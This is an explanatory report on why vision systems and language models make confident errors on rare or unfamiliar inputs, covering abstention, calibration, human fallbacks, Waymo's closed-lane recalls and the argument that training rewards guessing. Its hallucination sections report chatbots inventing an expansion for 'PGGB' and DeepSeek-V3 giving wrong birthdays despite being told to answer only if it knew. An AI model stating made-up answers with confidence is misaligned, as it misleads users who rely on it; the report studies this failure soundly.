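# Why language models and vision systems fail on rare inputs and seldom abstain, and how well human fallbacks work

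## What rare inputs, confident errors and abstention are

Language models, which produce text, and vision systems, which recognise things in images, learn from examples. Developers run a program on a large body of text or pictures and adjust its internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples. The finished model usually works well on inputs that resemble those examples. It still produces an output for other inputs, often with nothing to mark it as a guess. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, trace the problem to the basic design, in which a trained model returns a prediction for whatever input it receives.

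A *confident error* is a wrong answer given with high confidence or without any sign of doubt. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier that receives a selfie and, unless it can reject the picture, labels it as a dish. The equivalent in text is a fluent false statement. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular chatbots, "What does PGGB stand for?" One answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", the others gave different expansions, and all three were wrong. None said that it did not know or asked for context.

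The usual remedy is to let the system decline a case and pass it to a person, but that person can also be wrong. In January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus, then drove past it after a remote worker wrongly told the car that the bus had no active signals, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

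### Training data as a sample

Statisticians treat training data as a sample from a *distribution*, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible pair of an input and its correct label. They write it P(X, Y), where X is the input and Y is the label. For a camera on a car, X is the image and Y might be "pedestrian" or "lorry". Most methods assume that the inputs a model receives in use come from the same distribution as its training data, which Yang and colleagues call the closed-world assumption. A good test score is evidence about future performance only as far as that assumption holds.

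An *out-of-distribution (OOD) input* differs in source or kind from the training data. *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) describes a deployed classifier as receiving a mix of images from the training distribution and from elsewhere, with nothing to indicate where each image came from.

Inputs can differ from the training data because familiar things look different, which is *covariate shift*, or because a new kind of thing appears, which is *semantic shift*. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs while the relation between input and label stays the same. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) illustrates the difference with a driving example. A vision system trained only on daylight images faces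 covariate shift at night, when pedestrians are still pedestrians but the images are dark. A system trained on data without bicycles faces semantic shift when a cyclist appears, and a cyclist at night involves both shifts.

The two shifts call for different behaviour. At night the correct label is still on the system's list, so the system should keep finding it, or at least lower its confidence as its accuracy falls. For the bicycle, no label on the list is correct, so the only good response is to abstain. Language models fit this scheme loosely, because they write free text instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels. An unfamiliar dialect resembles covariate shift, while a question about something that happened after training is closer to the bicycle.

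An *edge case* is a situation so rare that the training data hold few or no examples of it, even though it occurs in the same environment the data came from. For example, mattresses occasionally end up in the fast lane of a motorway, but a developer's sample may not include one. Restricting a vehicle to one city and to daylight hours removes much of the covariate shift, but it doesn't rule out edge cases like this, because mattresses can fall onto the road under those conditions too.

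### Why rare cases add up

It is tempting to ignore events that almost never happen. The trouble is how many kinds of them there are. Suppose that a road network produces 10,000 types of unusual event, and that a car meets each type, on average, once in a million miles. A developer trains a system on one million miles of driving. The expected number of meetings with any one type is then exactly one, but the actual number varies by chance. If the meetings are independent and occur at a steady rate, the probability of no meeting at all is

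(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1/e ≈ 0.37.

So about 37% of the types, or 3,700, never appear in the training data. Each occurs about once in a million miles, but together they occur about once every 270 miles. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would meet an unseen type about 44 times a year.

More training data helps, but how much depends on how rare the rarest events are. A second million miles cuts the unseen share to about 14% and lengthens the interval between unseen types to roughly 740 miles, and ten million miles would leave hardly any of the 10,000 types unseen. But the example assumes that no type is rarer than one in a million miles. If there were another 100,000 types that each occur once in ten million miles, the car would again meet an unseen type every 270 miles, even after ten million miles of training. The number and rarity of such events on real roads have to be measured.

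The *missing mass* is the probability that the next example is of a kind absent from the sample. In the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai and colleagues describe a simple way to estimate it, the Good–Turing estimator, which is the share of training examples that occur exactly once. In the driving example, the developer expects 10,000 encounters with unusual events, and about 3,700 types turn up exactly once, so the estimate is 37%. That is also the true share of future unusual events that will be of an unseen type. The developer can therefore estimate the missing mass without knowing how many types exist, provided there is a sensible way to decide when two events are of the same type. In text, the equivalent of a rare event is a one-off fact, such as a private person's birthday, which may appear in a single document or in none.

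### Confidence and calibration

*Confidence* is the probability that a system assigns, or says it assigns, to its answer being right. In an image classifier it usually comes from the *softmax* function. For each of N possible classes the network computes a score, f₁ to f_N, which can be any number, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

S_i = exp(f_i / T) / [exp(f₁ / T) + … + exp(f_N / T)].

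The temperature T is 1 during training. The classifier predicts the class with the largest S_i. That value is its confidence, which Liang and colleagues call the softmax score.

A food classifier with three classes might score a picture 4 for pizza, 1 for salad and 0 for soup. The exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1.0, so the softmax values are about 94%, 5% and 2%, and the classifier answers "pizza" with 94% confidence. Raising the temperature T to 2 changes the values to 74%, 16% and 10%, which lowers the confidence but leaves the answer the same. If the picture is a selfie, the three values must still add up to 1, because the formula reserves no share for "none of these". If the selfie's pizza score is three points above the next highest, the classifier answers "pizza" with over 90% confidence, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

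Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) note in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* that people often treat softmax values as probabilities and that some researchers object to this. A language model applies softmax to its whole vocabulary each time it picks the next word or word fragment, so the values describe how likely a piece of text is to come next, not how likely a claim is to be true. A developer can also ask the model for a figure, as Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) do in *I-CALM* by having a model state its confidence in words.

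A confidence figure is useful only if it tracks accuracy. A system has good *calibration* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 800 of 1,000 answers given at 80% confidence are right. Calibration is a property of a group of answers, so a system can be well calibrated on familiar inputs and poorly calibrated on strange ones. Even perfect calibration isn't enough for choosing which answers to withhold, because a system could achieve it by giving every answer 70% confidence and being right 70% of the time. Choosing well requires wrong answers to get lower confidence than right ones, and a score can rank answers this way even when its values are poor probabilities.

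### Abstention, coverage and selective risk

*Abstention* means declining to answer, or asking for more information, because the answer is unknown or uncertain. *AbstentionBench* is a benchmark that tests whether language models abstain when they should. It includes questions that have unknown answers, leave out necessary details, contain false premises, depend on a subjective reading, or require newer information than the model has.

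Researchers use "refusal" for declining a request because of what the user might do with the answer. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a poison may well have the correct answer available. Zong and colleagues use "epistemic abstention" for declining when an answer is likely to be wrong, and "abstention" has that meaning from here on. The two are easy to confuse in practice because "I can't help with that" may express either. A model that refuses every harmful request can still fail to abstain, for example by inventing an expansion for PGGB.

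Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish uncertainty caused by *novelty*, where the input is too unlike the training examples, from uncertainty caused by *ambiguity*, where the model cannot recover the right relation between input and answer even when the input is familiar. A smudged digit that could be a 3 or an 8 is ambiguous. More training data would not help the model read it, because the information is missing from the picture, but more data of the right kind would help with the bicycle.

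In *selective prediction*, a system answers only when an uncertainty signal passes a threshold, and otherwise abstains. Geifman and El-Yaniv write such a system as a pair (f, g), where f is an ordinary classifier and g is a switch. The output is f(x) if g(x) = 1 and "don't know" if g(x) = 0. The system's *coverage* is the share of inputs it answers, and its *selective risk* is its error rate on those inputs.

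Suppose a classifier makes 60 errors when it has to answer all 1,000 inputs. With a threshold, it answers 900 and gets 18 wrong. Coverage is then 90%, and selective risk falls from 6% to 2% (18/900). Of the 100 inputs it abstained on, it would have got 42 wrong and 58 right. A low selective risk proves little on its own, because a system can reach it by answering only the easiest questions. The *risk-coverage curve* plots selective risk against coverage to show the trade-off between them.

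### When it pays to abstain

Where the threshold belongs depends on what an error costs. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and let a wrong answer cost L points. If the probability of being right is p, answering earns on average

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L.

Answering beats abstaining when this is greater than 0, that is, when p(1 + L) > L, or

p > L / (1 + L).

If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains (L = 1), the system should answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. The threshold rises to 75% for L = 3 and 90% for L = 9. With L = 0 the threshold is zero, so a guess is always worth making. An answer with an 80% chance of being right is worth giving at L = 3, where it gains 0.2 points on average, but not at L = 9, where it loses a full point on average. Kalai and colleagues illustrate how settings can differ by contrasting a made-up acronym with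 a made-up capacity limit for a lift.

The idea of abstaining predates modern neural networks. C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, developed it in 1957 for machines that read characters printed in magnetic ink on cheques. He returned to it in 1970 at IBM, and Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints both papers. The 1957 design has one channel for each character and another for rejection. Chow wrote that a misreading normally deserves much more weight than a rejection, because undetected errors are the main concern. Rejected characters went to a second scan or to manual inspection.

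Chow's rule is to reject an input when the probability of its most likely class falls below 1 − t, where

t = (W_r − W_c) / (W_e − W_c)

and W_e, W_r and W_c are the costs of an error, a rejection and a correct reading. Put in the points from above, as costs: W_e = L, W_r = 0 and W_c = −1. Then t = 1/(1 + L), and 1 − t = L/(1 + L), the same threshold as before.

The 1970 paper also shows how many errors each further rejection prevents. At threshold t, a fraction t of the borderline inputs would have been errors. That fraction is half at L = 1 and one in ten at L = 9, so at L = 9 about 90 of the next 100 cases that a slightly stricter threshold sends to a clerk would have been right anyway. As the threshold gets stricter, clerks have to handle more cases for each error avoided.

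All of this assumes that the probabilities are correct. In a 1972 paper, Fukunaga and Kessell simulated two classes and estimated their distributions from limited samples, as a designer must in practice. The error rate they predicted from the rejections was far below the actual rate. Novel inputs make the problem worse. The rule handles a smudged digit well because a good model splits its probability between 3 and 8, but it accepts the selfie because the model gives its answer a 94% probability.

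### Supervising and answering calls

*Deferral* means passing a case to a person or another system to decide. In a *human fallback*, a person decides the cases that the system does not decide alone. The term covers two different jobs.

One form of human fallback is continuous supervision. A safety driver in a test vehicle watches the road the whole time and takes over when something goes wrong. Because the driver does not wait for the vehicle to give a warning or signal uncertainty, they can catch confident errors. But the driver has to stay alert even though the system rarely needs intervention, and organisations have to check that the driver does. The NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists oversight of the safety driver among the issues in an earlier inquiry into vehicle testing.

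The other job is to help when the system requests it. In *remote assistance*, a distant person gives information or advice to a driverless vehicle, which continues to drive itself. The Austin car was a Level 4 vehicle, which on the industry's scale means that it requires no driver to take over and must bring itself to a safe stop if it fails. One person can help many machines this way because each needs help only occasionally. But the person sees only the cases that the system sends, so they never see its confident errors, and they lack the minutes of context that a driver in the seat would have had. People in both jobs are prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough.

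## Why vision systems are confident about things they have not seen

Vision systems make confident errors partly because of how they are built and partly because of what they pick up from their training data.

### The forced choice

An unknown object receives a known label unless some added rule rejects it, as happened with the selfie that was labelled a pizza. Ordinary training does not discourage this. The usual penalty for each training picture, the *cross-entropy loss*, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The penalty is 2.3 at a probability of 10%, 0.11 at 90% and 0.01 at 99%, so moving the probability closer to 100% always reduces it. Every training picture has a correct label on the list, so the network is never penalized for being confident about a picture that none of the labels fit. A developer can add a label for "none of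 these", but then has to supply examples of it, and a network trained to give selfies that label may still label a shoe as a pizza.

Being forced to choose a label explains why a classifier gets a strange picture wrong, but not why its confidence is high. A classifier with ten labels could give each one 10%, and a simple confidence threshold would then flag the picture. For one label to reach 99%, its score has to be much higher than all the others.

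### Confidence that grows with distance

Many networks use the *rectified linear unit*, or ReLU. In these networks, an extreme enough input is certain to produce large gaps between scores, as Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds constants. The ReLU then replaces negative results with zero and leaves positive results unchanged: σ(t) = max{0, t}.

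The proof starts from the fact that each ReLU is either on (passing its input through) or off (giving zero). For any fixed pattern of on and off, the whole network collapses into one linear formula,

f(x) = Vx + a,

where V has one row of weights for each class and a holds one constant for each class. All the inputs that produce the same pattern lie in a region with flat sides, and there are finitely many regions.

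Now take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α, which moves it along a straight line away from the origin. The regions are convex, so a line that leaves one can never re-enter it. Since there are only finitely many, the line must at some point enter a region that it never leaves. From there on, a single formula holds, and the gap between the scores of classes k and j is

α(V_k − V_j)·x + (a_k − a_j).

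The second part is fixed, while the first grows in proportion to α. If class k has the largest value of V_k·x, its lead over every other class grows without limit, so its softmax value approaches 1. The theorem requires that no two rows of V be identical within a region. Hein and colleagues call this a very weak condition because a normally trained network would hardly ever violate it. Ties between classes can still occur, but only along a negligible set of directions, which is why the theorem holds for "almost any" input.

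Suppose a classifier has two classes, cat and dog, and all its training examples lie within 2 units of the origin. Let α be the distance from the origin along some direction x of length 1. In the last region along that direction, the classifier computes a score of 0.8α + 1 for cat and 0.3α + 1 for dog, so the gap is 0.5α. Its confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−gap)).

| Distance | Gap | Confidence in "cat" | Confidence at temperature 2 |
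|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.993 |

The classifier's confidence is lowest at the edge of its training data and close to 100% at ten times that distance, where there are no training examples. Raising the temperature doesn't fix this. If the temperature is doubled, an input twice as far out gets the original confidence. A confidence threshold also fails to reject these distant inputs, because they score higher than images of real cats.

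Softmax alone doesn't cause this overconfidence. An older design, the *radial basis function* network, can also use softmax, but each training example adds a bump to its scores that fades with distance. Far from all the examples, the scores level out, and each of the K classes gets a probability close to 1/K. Hein and colleagues give a formula for the distance required. With two classes, a bump-width parameter γ of 1 and a total difference of 10 between the two classes' bump weights, any input more than about 2.5 units from its nearest training example gets a confidence between 49% and 51%.

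As Hein and colleagues point out, the theorem doesn't directly cover images, because it needs inputs that can grow without limit and pixel values have a maximum. It fits a classifier that takes raw measurements better, for example when a broken sensor reports 10,000 instead of 10 and the software doesn't cap the value.

Even so, a search can find inputs within the permitted range that a network classifies with high confidence. Hein and colleagues trained networks on batches that were half noise images, and penalised any confident answer on the noise. The networks still gave confident answers to slightly altered versions of such noise. A stricter method searched near each noise image for the most confidently classified image, changing each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and penalised the confidence there. This worked better, lowering confidence on noise and on unrelated collections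 of pictures while keeping about the same accuracy on the original task.

### The drift towards a constant

Most strange pictures from a camera are not extreme in the theorem's sense. A sketch of a dog or a photograph taken in fog has ordinary pixel values in an unfamiliar arrangement. For inputs like these, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that predictions tended to move towards one constant answer as inputs became less like the training data, which is nearly the opposite of runaway confidence.

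That answer is often close to the *optimal constant solution*, the single prediction that would minimise the average training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For a classifier, this is the share of each label in the training data. If the training pictures are 50% pizza, 30% salad and 20% soup, the classifier's output for a very strange picture should move towards those percentages.

Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, using convolutional networks for images and a small transformer for text. To measure how much each test set differed from the training data, they trained a separate, simple model to tell the two apart. The more easily it could do so, the closer the tested networks' predictions came to the constant. The pattern held for three loss functions, and for both artificial changes, such as added noise, and natural ones, such as sketches in place of photographs.

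In networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs, the weights in the later layers respond mostly to the few directions in which training examples vary. Signals from an unfamiliar input fall largely outside those directions and shrink as they pass through the layers. The output then depends mainly on the constants that the layers add, which by themselves produce something near the optimal constant solution, the single output that would minimize training loss if the network ignored its input.

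Whether the constant prediction a network falls back on is cautious depends on the training labels. If 95% of the scans in a medical dataset are healthy, the constant prediction is "healthy" with 95% confidence, which would be wrong for a scan showing an unfamiliar disease. Kang and colleagues also trained networks to predict the reward for each possible action, with 1 point for a right label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common labels, always choosing the same one would earn 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points on average, which is less than the 0 for abstaining, so a network that falls back on the constant abstains. Under the same rewards, always answering "healthy" for the scans would earn 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.75 points on average, so the network would answer.

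The two results are compatible. The theorem is a guarantee about ReLU networks and inputs of unlimited size, while the drift is an average tendency across many high-dimensional inputs. Kang and colleagues studied the drift for covariate shift, where the right label is still on the list. They found exceptions, including *adversarial* inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead the network, and they can't fully explain when the drift occurs. Transformers, which many newer vision systems use, fall outside the theorem because their attention layers are not piecewise linear, but they may still be overconfident on unfamiliar inputs.

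A classifier's average confidence on strange pictures does not show how many of them will pass a threshold. Suppose its mean confidence falls from 95% on familiar pictures to 60% on strange ones, but 50 of 1,000 strange pictures still get more than 99%. Those 50 will pass almost any threshold that lets familiar pictures through. The drop in average confidence is useful for detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) images, but it is little help with the ones that get the highest confidence.

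### Fooling images and shortcuts

The worst cases of misplaced confidence were easy to produce. In 2014, Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune started with random images, altered them repeatedly, and kept the changes that raised a classifier's confidence in a chosen label. The results looked like static or abstract patterns to people, but the classifier labelled them as a cheetah or a peacock with more than 99% confidence. Hein and colleagues list these "fooling images" among the reported cases of high confidence far from the training data.

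Such patterns can work because a classifier needs only the features that separate its labels. If spots are enough to tell cheetahs from the other animals on the list, training does little to make the network require a head or legs as well. A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being what makes the label correct. The standard example is grass in pictures of cows. A network that relies on grass may miss a cow on a beach and label an empty meadow "cow". A test set from the same source won't reveal the problem, because its cows stand on grass too.

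In 2019, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues collected natural photographs that trigger such failures. They started from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and picked the hard cases using ResNet-50, a standard network of the time. ImageNet-A holds 7,500 pictures that ResNet-50 mislabelled even though their subjects are on ImageNet's label list. ImageNet-O holds 2,000 pictures of things that are not on the list, but that ResNet-50 gave a listed label with high confidence. Another network of the same generation labelled only about 2% of ImageNet-A correctly.

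Newer models have largely overcome ImageNet-A. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images and released in 2021, labelled 77% of its pictures correctly, and Google's CoCa reached 90% in 2022. Earlier models did badly partly because the pictures were chosen for being ones that a particular network had mislabelled. But broader training data clearly helped as well, since an older network that matched CLIP on ordinary ImageNet pictures scored under 3% on ImageNet-A.

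Success on ImageNet-A doesn't carry over to ImageNet-O, where the right response is to reject every label. CLIP compares a picture with the captions the user supplies. One caption scores highest even when none fits, and softmax turns its score into a probability. Training on more kinds of object leaves fewer things unfamiliar, which makes this forced choice among wrong captions less common but doesn't eliminate it.

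### Familiar objects with one thing changed

Vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and write an answer, make a similar error when a familiar object has an unfamiliar detail. They make it even though they seem free of the forced choice, since they can name anything they have words for and can say that they are not sure.

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered images of well-known things and asked models to count. They added a leg to 91 animals, producing 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals, and showed each at three resolutions. They also changed car and shoe logos, flags, chess positions and game boards, and included optical illusions and grids with one odd cell. The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

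All five models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones their average accuracy was 17.05%, and for questions about the animals' legs it was 2.12%. Of all answers on altered pictures, 75.70% were the familiar one, such as four legs for a five-legged puma. When Vo and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions about the pictures, such as whether the puma was an animal with four legs, the models were right 25.11% of the time, which is worse than chance. People also made mistakes on the benchmark as a whole, scoring between about 45% and 96% under time limits.

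Two experiments repeated the idea with newer models. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of original and altered images from five areas, including brain scans in which the researchers had replaced the tumour region with the same region from another type of scan. To make the test harder, the prompts mentioned the usual fact before asking the question. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) used 554 pairs in which only a small count changes, such as the number of a rabbit's ears, and offered four possible answers.

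| Test | Who answered | Unaltered images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vo and colleagues | Average of 5 models | 100% | 17.05% |
| Sun and colleagues | GPT-5 | 78.3% | 46.7% |
| Sun and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.7% | 46.6% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | People | 98.9% | 97.5% |

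The higher scores in 2026 don't measure progress, because the pictures and question formats differ, and guessing among four options yields 25%. The comparison within each test is more informative. In the test by Alzahrani and colleagues, the change in difficulty hardly affected people, but the models lost 42 points and gave the usual count in 77% of their errors on altered images. Missing parts misled the models more than extra ones. They gave the usual count 64–67% of the time when a part was removed, compared with 22–36% when one was added.

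The evidence mostly suggests that the models picked up the detail but didn't use it. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of the models' vision encoders, which turn a picture into numbers, and it got the leg counts right 95.26% of the time, so the information was there before the language model processed it. Alzahrani and colleagues found that models paid less internal attention to the parts being counted when they gave the usual count.

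Recognising the object seems to trigger the error. In *CounterCount*, replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the error doesn't depend on naming the animal. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points. In the 2025 experiments, removing the background raised it by 21 points, to 38%. As with the cow and the grass, the model relies on a shortcut, but here the shortcut is a fact that is nearly always true. "Four" is the right answer for almost every real puma, so a model that skips the counting loses no accuracy on ordinary photographs.

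Warnings and extra effort help somewhat. In *CounterCount*, telling the models that some images had been altered and that they should count only what they could see raised average accuracy to 53.8%. Alzahrani and colleagues had switched reasoning off for their main test. Turning it on in four open models added 3.8 points, but they didn't try this with the study's two commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. The main figures therefore describe answers given without reasoning, not the best the models can do. Sun and colleagues supplied enlarged views of the altered part, which helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 but made little difference to several open models or even made them worse. When Vo and colleagues gave o4-mini tools to crop and zoom, it used them on only about 30% of the questions, and its accuracy rose from 23% to 25%.

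These tests show systematic errors but are weaker evidence about confidence. Vo and colleagues asked for a number in brackets, and Alzahrani and colleagues offered four counts with no way to decline, so a model that might have hedged in an ordinary conversation could not do so. Vo and colleagues plausibly interpret the rare use of tools as overconfidence, but they inferred this from behaviour and did not compare stated confidence with accuracy.

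### Closed lanes and a police traffic break

The cause of an error is harder to isolate on the road than in a test with paired pictures. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes the two incidents that the DMV cited. Three cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Another had tried to pass highway patrol officers on Highway 280 in San Francisco while they were using their vehicles to slow all the traffic behind them (a traffic break). That car drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo then suspended its freeway service nationwide.

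On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Rivers reports that each appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. The first concerns closed freeway lanes, which Waymo cars had entered eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November, without collisions or injuries. Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy. The second concerns police officers and others who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). Waymo had finished updating the software for that problem on 6 November.

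The official record leaves open whether the cars entered closed lanes because a network confidently took cones for open road. The fullest account of causes comes from an earlier recall, which Waymo decided on in June after 13 entries into construction zones in April and May. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company gives two possible causes, which may have acted separately or together: the cars failed to recognise the zone, or they wrongly gave priority to avoiding other hazards. The second need not involve a recognition failure, since a car could identify every cone correctly and still choose the wrong lane. For the November recall, Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, quotes an official description of the cars as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which also covers both perception and the decision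 that follows it.

The June remedy improved recognition of construction zones, made the cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one, and allowed more use of remote assistance. Slowing down is a sensible response to uncertainty, but it happens only if the car detects that it might be in a construction zone. All the affected cars had the new software by 29 June, but the entries resumed by October. Another update on 6 November was meant to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, Wilkins reports, but three cars drove into a coned-off closure three days later.

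Rivers cites Waymo's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The eleven closed-lane entries don't contradict this claim, because none caused a collision and so none would appear in a count of crashes. A crash rate also averages over all the miles that the cars drive, most of them ordinary. Comparing the number of entries per freeway mile for Waymo's cars and for human drivers would be fairer, but the recall reports include neither figure.

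The entries also came in clusters. Of the 13 in the June recall, one happened on 11 April, five on 19 April and seven on 18 May. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same set of cones, whereas human drivers differ from one another. The earlier estimate of how often a car meets an unseen type of event assumed that these encounters were independent. That assumption fails for a fleet, because every car that passes an unusual closure can make the same mistake until someone intervenes. Before Waymo's cars can return to California's freeways, the company has to show that they can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions, which a low average crash rate can't show.

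## Why language models learn to guess

A language model can write "I don't know", since it isn't limited to a fixed list of labels, but it often guesses instead. In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). It gave three different dates, all wrong.

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next word or word fragment in a huge body of text. In *post-training*, developers use more examples and rewards to turn it into an assistant that follows instructions and, ideally, admits when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue in an April 2026 *Nature* article, which supersedes their 2025 preprint, that pretraining creates a pressure to guess and that the usual way of scoring models keeps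 post-training from removing it. They support the claim about pretraining with a mathematical proof, but their claim about scoring is an argument about incentives, with less direct evidence.

### From writing statements to judging them

False statements in the training text can teach a model falsehoods, but the proof shows that errors arise even when every training statement is true. This result can't hold for every possible model, because a model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does one that only recites its training documents. But both do badly at the goal of pretraining, which is to match the probabilities of text in general, including text the model has not seen.

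The main step is to show that writing true statements is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones. Take a set of plausible statements, such as "Mia's birthday is 1 April" and the same sentence with every other date. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of errors, with |V| and |E| the number of statements in each. In what Kalai and colleagues call the "Is-It-Valid" problem, the task is to label each statement in a test as valid or not. Half the test items are valid statements, drawn in proportion to how often they occur in the training text, and half are errors, drawn with equal probability.

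This test works on any language model without further training, because the model already assigns a probability to every piece of text. The model accepts a statement if the statement's probability is above 1/|E| and rejects it otherwise. A birthday has 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364, or about 0.27%. A model that has learned Mia's birthday gives the right date a probability near 100% and the other dates almost none, so it passes. A model that has learned nothing about Mia gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is just below the threshold, so it rejects every date, including the true one. It labels all the errors correctly and all the valid statements wrongly, so it scores 50%, the same as random guessing.

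### The lower bound on errors

Theorem 1 in the *Nature* article links the two tasks. For any language model and any error-free training text,

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is the probability that a statement the model writes is false, and err_iiv is the model's error rate on the Is-It-Valid test. The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their total probability in the training text.

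The proof covers the two kinds of mistake a classifier can make. One is accepting a false statement, which happens when the model writes that statement with a probability above the threshold of 1/|E|. The test draws each false statement with probability 1/(2|E|), so each wrong acceptance adds more than twice as much to the model's rate of writing errors as it does to the classifier's error rate on the test.

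The classifier wrongly rejects a true statement if the model assigns it a probability below the threshold. Such statements make up some share of the training text, and a calibrated model must assign at least that share of its own probability to statements below the threshold. Only a little of this probability can go to true statements, because there are at most |V| of them and each gets no more than 1/|E|. The rest must go to false statements. The correction |V|/|E| accounts for the probability assigned to true statements, and δ accounts for any miscalibration.

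Suppose users ask about the birthdays of 100 people equally often, and a model has learned 80 of them. The training text always gives a date and never "I don't know". For the other 20 people, the model spreads its probability over all 365 dates. On the test it wrongly rejects the valid statements about these people, which are 20% of all valid statements. Valid statements are half of the items, so err_iiv is 10%. Both the right date and "I don't know" count as valid answers, so the ratio of valid to false answers is 2/364, or 0.5%. The model is calibrated, so δ is 0. By the theorem, at least 19.5% of its answers must be false. The actual figure is 19.9%, because one guess in 365 is right.

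If the model instead always answers "I don't know" for the 20 people, it makes no errors, and the theorem still holds because δ rises to 20%. The model now puts all of its probability above the threshold, on the 80 known dates and the 20 abstentions, but those answers account for only 80% of the probability in the training text. Pretraining heavily penalizes abstaining so much more often than the training text does. Under the cross-entropy loss, a date in that text adds 5.9 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 1/365, and an infinite amount if the model gave it zero. A pretrained model learns to imitate people who know the answer and therefore don't write "I don't know".

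There is also a general reason to expect a small δ after pretraining. Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on statements above the threshold and the training text puts 80% there. Multiplying the model's probabilities for those statements by the same constant and rescaling the rest would reduce the loss, so a model flexible enough to make that adjustment will tend to make it during training. Measurements of related kinds of calibration support this expectation. OpenAI's plots, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards good outputs.

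### Facts that appear only once

Using the theorem requires an estimate of how often a model will fail the Is-It-Valid test. For facts that follow no pattern, the training data alone can provide one. Kalai and colleagues define the *singleton rate* as the share of training examples whose question is answered exactly once in the data. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear once, a pretrained model should give false answers to at least about 20% of birthday questions.

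The errors concern people who don't appear in the training data at all. A model with a perfect memory would be right about everyone who appears once (the singletons), but the number of singletons is used to estimate how many errors to expect. This method is the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass, which Alan Turing devised and the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953.

A small example shows why it works. Suppose a text mentions birthdays ten times: Einstein's five times, Marie Curie's three times, and those of two private people once each. If we set one mention aside at random and treat it as the next to arrive, there is a 20% chance that the person doesn't appear in the other nine, because two of the ten mentions are of people mentioned only once. So 20% is a fair estimate of the chance that the next birthday will be new.

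Ten mentions are too few for a reliable estimate, but the margin of error shrinks as the number of examples grows. According to a formula in the supplement by Kalai and colleagues, there is 99% certainty that the estimate is within 6 percentage points of the true missing mass for 10,000 examples, and within 0.6 points for a million.

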